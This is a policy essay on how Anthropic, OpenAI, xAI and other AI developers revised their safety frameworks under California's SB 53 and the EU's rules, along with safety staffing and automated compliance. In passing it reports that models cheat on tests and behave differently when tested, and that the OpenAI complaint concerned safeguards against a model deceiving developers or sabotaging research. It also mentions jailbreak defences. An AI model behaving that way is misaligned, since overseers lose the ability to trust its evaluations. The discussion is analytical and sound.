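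Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments were acting slowly, and that a company might be unable to build the higher safeguards alone. For example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

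The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting model weights from state-backed thieves is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic will delay development on its own only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. It has replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally.

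The threshold for automated AI research shows why such rules are hard to write. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two otherwise would, and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, and acknowledges that the idea has been difficult to define precisely.

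### One policy for Anthropic and another for the law

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 began to require one. It was the first major developer to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said in its announcement that the RSP would continue to reflect what it considered best practice, even where that exceeded or differed from the law. Under a matching rule now in the RSP, Anthropic will use separate documents to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from the RSP's scope.

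The table compares the two July 2026 texts. For the compliance framework, it also relies on *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how twelve developers have revised their safety frameworks.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Frontier Compliance Framework, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Voluntary policy on the risks Anthropic prioritises most | Compliance with SB 53 and other legal requirements |
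| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sabotage and loss of control, including automated research; harmful manipulation |
| Catastrophic risk | Plain meaning, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | Deals with legal definitions, such as California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
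| Main contents | Keep at least ASL-3 protections; publish Risk Reports; get outside review of some reports; commission a yearly outside check of procedures | Sort models into risk tiers; reduce the risks; protect model weights; test security controls regularly; respond to incidents |
| Revisions | Board approval; new text public by the day it takes effect | Changelog with justifications within 30 days |
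| Earlier versions | Public | Withdrawn, though the changelog describes them |

The compliance framework covers more risks than version 3 of the RSP. Williams and Freund note that version 3 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. The compliance framework includes all three, along with harmful manipulation, which Anthropic added in March 2026. With that addition, the framework has the same four categories as the EU's Code, and its changelog uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk". Anthropic seems to have written one document for both California and Europe.

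California's definition also covers smaller disasters. An AI-assisted attack that killed 100 people would be catastrophic under that definition, but probably not in the RSP's sense. Anthropic does not object to the lower threshold in law, and recommended a definition in line with California's in a June 2026 policy proposal (Anthropic, 2026).

It makes sense to keep the documents apart, because an RSP written to satisfy every law would need sections on nuclear weapons and manipulation, even if the people who run it didn't consider these the greatest dangers. The RSP's 2026 changelog entries concern capability thresholds, Risk Reports and outside review, and none mentions a legal duty. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. These entries fit the idea that separating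 the documents keeps box-ticking out of the core policy, but they don't show how anyone spent their time.

The split also creates some mapping work, because Anthropic has to carry changes from one document to the other. It revised the RSP's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons on 26 May, and the compliance framework's on 8 June. It clarified the RSP's threshold for automated research on 2 April, but apparently did not make a corresponding change in the compliance framework until 8 June. For about two months, the company may therefore have had two slightly different definitions of the same danger. Other material is easier to reuse. Williams and Freund think the Risk Reports contain roughly what California expects in its regular risk summaries and what the EU expects in its model reports.

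The opposite worry is that Anthropic put its stronger promises in a document the law does not enforce. Anthropic has designated the compliance framework, not the RSP, as its framework under SB 53. If the state accepts this, it probably cannot fine Anthropic for missing a Risk Report or skipping an outside review that only the RSP requires.

Zhu gives an example from security. Version 2.2 of the RSP called for plans to audit the security programme, and Anthropic expected these to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample audits of whether its defences worked, and attacks by well-known outside experts. Version 3 omitted this passage. The commitment now appears in a much vaguer form in the compliance framework, which is meant for regulators and states that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

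So the text written for the law covers more risks than the RSP but seems to promise less about them. The RSP still matters legally, because SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could include a false claim to have followed the RSP. But Anthropic can weaken the RSP whenever its board agrees. If it did, much would depend on the compliance framework alone, and such a document can satisfy a law without being very protective. METR (2025) published a template based mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on SB 53, and says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

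### What the old policy did inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3 of Anthropic's RSP, has given the most detailed inside account of how a safety framework affects people's work. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP.

Karnofsky's clearest example of success is protection against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic's researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the RSP required robust protection. Engineers also had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure that partners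 selling the models used the same classifiers. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities, but a public commitment backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without a very similar commitment.

This is close to the argument that outside rules give a safety lead something to appeal to. But Karnofsky is unsure whether jailbreak protection for a few kinds of weapons deserved so much of the company's effort.

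Karnofsky is more ambivalent about the RSP's effect on security. It prompted Anthropic to build up its security staff and capabilities, which Karnofsky considers good. Much of the work went into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave the company's systems, which makes such large files harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that this led the company to neglect less glamorous measures that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy so that the standard did not have to cover sophisticated insiders.

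The higher safety levels had worse effects. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well reach the next thresholds within two years, and the safeguards people expected the policy to require then might have forced the company to pause for years. Preparing for them felt like a choice between projects that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary incremental work. The possibility of a pause also put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that the models had not reached the threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but outsiders can't easily check whether he is right.

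Karnofsky describes crowding out as a risk but does not measure how much has occurred. Safety-minded employees do much of the work that safety policies create, so a demanding rule with little benefit can divert them from more important tasks. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

Anthropic's first RSP required a full round of capability tests every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, because the old schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic was relaxing a rule it had just broken, since the latest round had finished three days late, but its public history of the policy records that the extra time improved the round (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting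 it reason step by step. This is a small example of the multitask problem, since a missed deadline is much easier to see than a poor test.

Documentation sometimes helped. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report explaining why its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that gathering the information in one place showed where the safeguards were weakest. The report also made the safeguards harder to weaken later, because when colleagues proposed exemptions or changes to the filters, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain them in the next update.

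Karnofsky's account concerns one policy that the company imposed on itself, and overlapping laws played no part in the problems it describes. He was also defending a revision he had led, which gave him some reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. His account is still relevant to the laws because it suggests that the content of a requirement matters at least as much as how many rulebooks contain it. An ambitious but achievable goal mobilised the company, but a goal that nobody knew how to reach distorted its judgement. The unreachable goal would have had the same effect even if California and the EU had adopted it in identical words.

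### What critics thought of version 3

Some people felt misled because Anthropic had let its promise to pause look more binding than it was. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund report that critics now have less confidence in Anthropic's new commitments. Others maintain that the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

Anthropic had already dropped, in March 2025, a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change after the release of Claude 4 Opus that May. Anthropic's page of past versions did not highlight the change, though a marked-up copy linked from the page discussed it.

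Anthropic explained version 3 at much greater length, but incompletely. Zhu identified 86 significant changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic's announcement omitted 27 of the 86. For example, it did not mention that the company had stopped promising to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous version, but it did not publish one for this revision, its largest.

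Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI, though the views are their own. Their first reaction was negative, mainly because they think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies a release will not have the same effect. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

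Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's policy as they studied the details. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would break. Anthropic's existing safeguards stayed in place, and no other frontier developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed a minimum number of staff or amount of money to its roadmap, or required board approval before releasing especially capable models.

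I find their conclusion reasonable on honesty, but it also shows how little the laws protect. When Anthropic welcomed SB 53 in December, it said the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their voluntary transparency practices. A promise to pause is not a transparency practice, and SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing that promise eight weeks after the law took effect. Fear of penalties probably wasn't the main reason, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law.

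### One framework or several?

Zhu's collection has one framework each from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI has two. It kept its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, and published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The timing suggests that the second framework is at least partly a response to the new laws, as at Anthropic.

The table shows Zhu's count of significant changes to the main frameworks. Each cell lists how many commitments the developer weakened, strengthened and added, in that order. "Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved elsewhere, and those that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

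| Developer | Latest revision that Zhu traced from before 2026 | Revision that Zhu traced from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024: 47, 10, 22 | February: 56, 4, 26 |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025: 17, 7, 8 | April: 6, 10, 11 |
| Meta | None | April: 11, 13, 57 |
| OpenAI | April 2025: 30, 2, 10 | None |
| xAI | December 2025: 1, 3, 5 | June: 24, 10, 10 |

xAI adapted its framework to the laws most visibly. Two days before SB 53 took effect, it replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which is the term the law uses. That revision changed little and mostly strengthened the text. In June 2026, however, xAI removed a numerical limit. It had promised to release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, and had planned to add limits based on other tests. Now it applies unspecified "systemic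 risk acceptance criteria", a phrase that echoes the EU's rules. The old limit was very lax, so its removal may make little difference to safety. But an outsider could have checked whether xAI met it, and nobody can do that with the new wording.

Google DeepMind's framework became vaguer before the penalties existed. One of its thresholds for automated research had been progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024. In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed this to progress accelerating from "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an appropriate governance function. The framework's first revision after SB 53 took effect strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

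Meta's April 2026 framework dropped one of the company's firmest rules but added 57 commitments, far more than any other developer added. The old framework ruled out releasing a model with "high" risk. The new one allows release if Meta has strong additional evidence that its safeguards bring the risk down to a moderate level or lower, and Meta stated this change openly in its changelog. The added commitments made the framework longer and, in many places, more specific.

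Microsoft made a smaller change in February 2026, when it went from discussing possible improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve. It explained that it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations". The EU's Code requires an assessment at least every twelve months. The laws may therefore have led Microsoft to lower its practice to the legal minimum, which is the opposite of what supporters of a common minimum hope for.

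### Did penalties make the wording vaguer?

Before 2026, 78% of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced across all developers weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. Anthropic accounts for a large part of both figures. Without it, the share fell from 76% to 60%, based on Zhu's counts. Developers also added 121 new commitments in the later period, up from 52 in the earlier one, though nearly half of the 121 came from Meta.

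These figures do not support the fear that legal liability would weaken frameworks in general. They also do not show that the laws made frameworks firmer, because the two periods cover different companies and only a few revisions each. When a developer replaces a number with a general phrase, it gives up the commitment a regulator could most easily enforce. But Google DeepMind did this before SB 53 applied and xAI did it afterwards, so liability cannot be the only cause. Developers may have found, as Anthropic did, that their early thresholds were hard to apply.

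Policy changes have not become easier to identify, although both SB 53 and the EU's Code require developers to explain them. Zhu found that for 64% of the changes across eight revisions, a reader of the company's own explanation could not tell what had changed and in which direction. The share was 60% in revisions before 2026 and 67% in later ones. In about half of the unclear cases, the explanation mentioned the general subject but not the specific change.

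About 70% of weakened commitments were hard to spot, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Vague explanations account for almost all of this difference, since companies left weakened and strengthened commitments out of their changelogs at similar rates (33% and 30%). Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes, and notes that people who write changelogs may think in broad themes and overlook individual clauses.

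xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, according to Zhu, including the one in June 2026. If that revision counts as material under SB 53, xAI should have published a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification", and Zhu applied a stricter test than a court might, so this does not establish a violation. It is, however, a straightforward question for California's attorney general to ask.

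Zhu's counts are weakened by their reliance on Anthropic's Claude models, which helped classify the changes, including those in Anthropic's own policy. No person other than Zhu independently checked the results. Different Claude models agreed closely on whether a change was significant and whether it weakened a commitment, but much less on how clearly a company had announced a change. The counts of weakened commitments are therefore more reliable than the counts of unclear announcements.

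Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy, which software can produce automatically, would provide most of this information with almost no effort. For one later revision of the RSP, the marked-up copy showed all five significant changes, while Anthropic's written summaries fully identified only three. Publishing a marked-up copy would be one of the few new duties that add useful information without taking much of safety staff's time.

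### The complaint against OpenAI

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned how to read one of these frameworks. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

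OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to act on its own over long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. It conceded the wording was ambiguous and planned to clarify it, but was confident it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI wrote the disputed passage in April 2025, months before California passed SB 53 and made such commitments enforceable. As with the Hugging Face breach, a crosswalk could not have settled the matter, because the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI's own text meant.

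Zhu found no later version of the Preparedness Framework by September 2026. If OpenAI clarifies the passage to match its own reading, the framework will become more precise and, by The Midas Project's reading, less demanding.

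## Safety and compliance staffing at AI developers

When a developer adapts its safety policy to a new law, or writes a second policy for regulators as Anthropic did, people who would otherwise have been testing models may have to do the work. If compliance specialists do it instead, researchers lose only the time they spend answering the specialists' questions. Specialists could even add to safety work, for example by finding a safeguard that has stopped working.

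Headcounts, job advertisements and accounts from safety staff give some idea of whether safety effort is shifting from reducing risk to mapping requirements, but none of them records how staff divide their hours.

### How many people work on safety

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people at the leading AI developers focus on safety. According to Mentat's commentary on the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the count was about 373 full-time staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies employ more than 11,000 people, so safety staff make up about 3.4%.

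Mentat points out that the column does not define a safety role. Alignment researchers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff do very different jobs, and a count could include any or all of them. The average also doesn't show the large differences between companies. OpenAI reportedly has about 200 safety staff and xAI two or three. If the 373 includes those figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

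A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. An informal tally from 2025 counted only full-time technical safety researchers, and found about 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It left out engineers who build safeguards into products and anyone who works on safety for only part of the week. The broader estimate for OpenAI was 200. The company grew between the two estimates, but growth alone is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference.

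The definition of safety staff also affects trends. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's statement that nearly half of OpenAI's "AGI safety" staff had left. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can, so this was a specialised group. A count that included content moderation staff could have risen over the same months.

Reorganisations also make safety staff harder to count. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains that senior staff in existing teams took over the work and that nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, and told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement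 all report to its head of safety. A count by team name could have shown a steep fall in safety staff while the same people were still doing the same work.

For judging whether compliance work crowds out safety work, the number of safety staff matters more than their share of headcount. Even when the definition of safety staff stays fixed, the share can fall while the number rises. Mentat notes that OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its headcount in 2026. If a company with 3,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, grew to 6,000 with 150 in safety, safety's share would drop from 3.3% to 2.5%, but the company would have 50 more people to test its models.

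Published research is another measure of safety effort, and it is closer to the work that compliance might crowd out. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The safety share of OpenAI's output was rising, while Anthropic's had fallen steadily. The data end in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so that law's duties cannot explain the fall. A more likely explanation, suggested in the analysis, is that Anthropic's product and capability teams began to publish more. The analysis gives a short blog post the same weight as a major paper.

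Safety headcounts are almost useless for detecting crowding out, because a researcher who stops testing models and spends the year on documents for regulators still counts as safety staff. The headcounts do show how little slack there is. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulation-related tasks. The same share of the 11,000 staff at the four developers would be about 147 people, or two for every five safety staff in Olson's count. The comparison is crude, since the estimate covers regulation in general and most of the work probably falls to people who would never test an AI model. Even so, safety teams of this size could not absorb an ordinary company's compliance work without losing much of their research.

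### Who does the compliance work

Anthropic's job advertisements show how it has divided the work. Its advert for a *Regulatory Programs Manager* in Dublin was online by July 2025, before California passed SB 53. The compliance programme it describes covered AI law, privacy, content moderation, online safety and copyright. The manager would write and maintain the compliance documents, carry out risk assessments and look after customer help pages, working with lawyers, engineers and product teams.

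By May 2026 Anthropic was advertising a job devoted solely to frontier AI regulation. The advertisement, *AI Compliance Officer*, describes a senior, full-time post, also in Dublin, with a salary of €200,000 to €255,000 and the prospect of leading a small team. The officer reports to the head of the Integrity & Compliance department and works closely with the company's lawyers, its security and safeguards staff, and the team responsible for its scaling policy. The duties include keeping a common set of internal controls up to date and "mapped back to specific regulatory obligations".

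Anthropic's advert asks for experience running compliance programmes in a regulated industry. Familiarity with how developers build and test AI systems is preferred but not required, and it can come "even from a non-technical background". Anthropic was evidently not looking for one of its own researchers to fill the post, which fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on dividing up tasks.

Two adverts from one company are limited evidence. They do not show how many people work on compliance, whether the second post replaced the first, or whether the salary came from money that could have paid for a researcher.

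The new post could also strengthen safety work. In the "lines of defence" model of risk management, which some companies borrow from banking, the first line runs the business and its safeguards, and the second sets standards and checks the first line's work. Anthropic wants the compliance officer to own some second-line controls, test controls on a fixed schedule, and regularly report serious risks to the board. A safety engineer who had failed to get a weakness fixed would then have another way to reach the directors. The effect on safety depends largely on whether the officer tests the safeguards or only checks that someone has filed the right document. The job advert is consistent with either approach.

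Some of the work will fall on technical staff however large the compliance department becomes. The officer described in the advert would review documents for regulators and coordinate other teams' contributions, but would not write the technical parts. For the risk summaries that California requires with each new model, the people who ran the tests are best placed to explain the results. To follow the EU's Code, engineers have to find the root cause of a serious incident. Security staff will have to show an Illinois auditor how they protect the model weights.

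Each of these tasks takes longer if several authorities ask about it separately. A compliance officer can save researchers time by reusing their first answer if the next authority asks roughly the same question. Banks have found that examiners often ask different questions, which is why the banks' security engineers still spend so much time on examinations.

Hiring data might show whether Anthropic's approach is typical. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analyses the vacancies that the leading developers advertised in early March 2026. The table gives its figures for the two companies with the most detailed results.

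| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The same analysis found that OpenAI had 21 vacancies in chip development, or 3% of its total, which implies about 700 open roles. Around 50 of these were in research. xAI had 27 vacancies for people to produce or label training data, roughly ten times the reported size of its safety team.

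Denain and Hutcheson caution that job adverts show the staff a company wants rather than the staff it has, and that one advert can lead to any number of hires, including none. Their categories also do not separate safety research from other research, or compliance from other office work. Judging by the figures, if safety teams are losing new posts to other departments, they seem to be losing them mainly to sales. But sales staff compete with safety researchers only for money, while compliance officers also need the researchers' time. Even a small number of compliance posts could therefore affect research in a way that a large sales department does not.

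Job postings would allow a better comparison. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the organisation was still updating in late November 2026. A researcher could sort these into safety research, other research and compliance, and compare the months before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. If compliance vacancies rose while safety research vacancies kept pace with those for other research, developers would seem to be staffing compliance separately. If safety research vacancies fell behind, it would be more plausible that compliance work was displacing safety research. The researcher could also check whether adverts for safety researchers had begun to list regulatory reports among their duties.

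Even this comparison would have weaknesses. SB 53 applies to both companies, so neither can serve as a control. Both had been preparing for the EU's rules since well before January, and Anthropic published its plan for complying with California's law in December. Some of the hiring could therefore have happened before the January cutoff.

### What safety staff say limits their work

The people who test frontier models mostly complain about time, access and money. In late July 2026, a week after the attack on Hugging Face, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release. Outside testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on requests, which they reach before they can finish a thorough evaluation. Tests have also become more expensive because larger ones use far more computing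 power.

Good test material costs money too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid against him. Models have also begun to cheat on tests and to detect when they are being tested, which makes results harder to interpret.

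Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributes the short test periods, restricted access and expensive tests to testers' need to stay on good terms with developers, who choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models. If Chan is right, regulation could ease these constraints. The EU's Code already recommends giving outside evaluators at least twenty business days. But the testers were complaining almost a year after the Code took effect, a few days before the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act. Either developers were not following the recommendation, or many of these releases fell under the exceptions to the Code's rules on outside evaluation. The next year should show whether enforcement gives testers more time.

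David Robinson led the work on the safety reports for 12 launches during three and a half years at OpenAI, and resigned in October 2026 with an essay in The Atlantic. In that role, he would probably have noticed if paperwork were crowding out safety work. His essay instead objects that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to the summary in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) quotes his description of "perpetual sprints" and his view that people need to "look deeper" than new rules and laws. He called OpenAI's culture "broken" in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

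Robinson wants AI developers to resemble nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. This would not mean less procedure, since nuclear plants achieve it partly through expensive quality checks that require a lot of documentation. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that these requirements account for 23% of the cost of the concrete in a nuclear plant and 41% of the cost of the steel. The fast pace Robinson complains about also adds to compliance work, because under California's law a company that launches twice as many models has twice as many reports to write and less time for each. If its safety team is short of time, the release schedule and the law both contribute.

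These accounts might understate the burden of regulation. Outside testers do not file reports with California or the AI Office, so they would not feel the burden directly. People who resign because they think a company is careless have little reason to complain that it faces too many rules. A researcher who merely found the paperwork tiresome would probably not write an essay about it for a national magazine. In banking, most of the testimony comes from industry groups and is biased toward overstating the burden.

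The frontier laws are also new. When Robinson left, SB 53 had been in force for nine months and the EU's duties for fourteen, so he spent most of his time at OpenAI before either took effect. Documentation requirements can grow well beyond what legislators intended. A 1969 American law requires federal agencies to write a statement on the environmental effects of major projects. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 GAO estimate that the average statement took 1,675 days (more than four and a half years) and that each cost between $250,000 and $2 million. If reports on AI models grew in the same way, they could easily become the main limit on a safety team's work.

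Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic is the closest thing to testimony from an AI developer that rules can divert safety staff, though the rules were the company's own. He and Robinson both attribute much of the harm to deadlines.

### What AI could take over

Writing for the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI itself will make compliance much cheaper. The two generally disagree about how strictly to regulate the technology. AI systems that can do a wide range of computer tasks should be able to follow changes in the law, turn legal requirements into internal procedures, file reports, train employees and write to regulators. They could also run many safety tests, attack other models to find weaknesses, and watch for incidents.

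This list combines paperwork, such as filing reports, with substantive safety work that a law may happen to require, such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Automating the paperwork could free people for safety work, and automating the safety work would let the same people do more of it. O'Keefe and Frazier also name tasks that AI would not make much cheaper. Some tests need human participants, guards have to protect data centres in person, and AI cannot shorten a six-month wait required by a rule.

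The next table applies their reasoning to the frontier laws.

| Task | What AI could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Following new laws | Find every change and compare it with existing controls | Choose between readings of an unclear clause |
| Mapping clauses | Draft the crosswalk and point out small differences in wording | Confirm that the company's actual practice meets the clause |
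| Reports on new models | Collect the test results and write a draft | Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Incident reports | Build a timeline and write a version for each authority | Decide whether the incident qualifies, and correct its cause |
| Testing | Run standard tests and automated attacks | Design tests for new dangers, and judge whether a model cheated |
| Audits | Find the documents that the auditor requests | Explain why the company made its decisions |

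The cost of mapping would probably fall faster than that of anything else in the table. Mapping consists largely of comparing texts, and AI could reread all of them whenever a legislature amends a law. AI might well have caught the mistaken 15-day deadline in one published comparison of the state laws. The judgements in the last column are harder to hand over to AI, partly because a company needs a person who is accountable for them. OpenAI's disputes over whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable and over what its own framework required both depended on such judgements.

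If AI did all the mapping for the invented developer with four rulebooks, it would save 2 of the 11.5 person-years that the developer needs for compliance with a common control set, or about 17%. In the example, nine tenths of all compliance work, including mapping, does not need a researcher. If AI did all of that work, 1.15 person-years would remain.

How much research time automation frees depends on who was doing the compliance work before. A company whose researchers had done all of it would regain 10.35 person-years of research. A company that had hired compliance staff would save their salaries but gain no research time, because its researchers were already doing the 1.15 person-years of work that remain. Automation would help most at the developer with only ten safety staff, which would otherwise have to hire about ten compliance specialists, doubling the team. Small developers currently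 have few duties under the state laws, but cheap compliance would weaken one of the main arguments for exempting them.

AI has improved a good deal since O'Keefe and Frazier published their paper in January 2026. Epoch AI reported in October that the value of coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers, measured at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Safety researchers can use such agents too, and may get more done even if their compliance duties stay the same. But the agents also speed up the development of new models, each of which needs testing and a report.

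Cheaper compliance also has drawbacks. Regulators may ask for more documents if they become cheaper to produce, as happened when banks' common list of controls grew after its launch. A company may also learn less from a report its staff did not write, whereas Anthropic's staff found weak points in their safeguards by writing one. An AI system could also look for weak points, but this would help only if the company asked it to and someone acted on what it found.

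Trust is a more serious problem when AI runs the tests. A company could mislead a compliance system into reporting no problem, and O'Keefe and Frazier would deny legal protection to any company that did so. The testers told Axios that the models themselves have also begun to behave differently when tested. A developer that used one model to evaluate another would need people to check both.

In a related essay, the law professor Paul Ohm expects compliance costs to fall close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain, and they worry about laws that take effect before there are tools to make compliance cheap. They suggest "automatability triggers", clauses that bring a law into force only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law that bans exporting a model's weights without permission if the model would make a person without advanced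 training 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%.

A trigger like this would spare small companies an expensive evaluation, but its error rate would be very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to see it correctly identify about 300 of them in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Probably far fewer dangerous models exist, and finding out whether a model is dangerous currently takes slow work by human experts. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that triggers are hard to design and that a dangerous capability could arrive before the tool meant to detect it. In that case, the law would not yet apply to the models it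 was written for.

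## Proposals to replace many AI rules with one

AI may make it cheaper to comply with many rulebooks, but Congress could also reduce their number. The usual proposal is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) quotes two members of Congress who warn that innovators may otherwise have to navigate "dozens of different legal regimes". According to CSIS, the federal government also wants to replace the patchwork of state laws to reduce companies' compliance burden.

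The argument for preemption assumes that state laws cause a lot of duplicate work and that companies would use the time saved to reduce risk. Its supporters are mostly concerned with innovation. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the main House bill, says Congress must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". A company with less paperwork could use the extra time to test a model or to sell it, and preemption alone gives it no reason to choose testing.

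### Attempts since 2025

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. President Donald Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had such laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not deter states from enacting more. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026.

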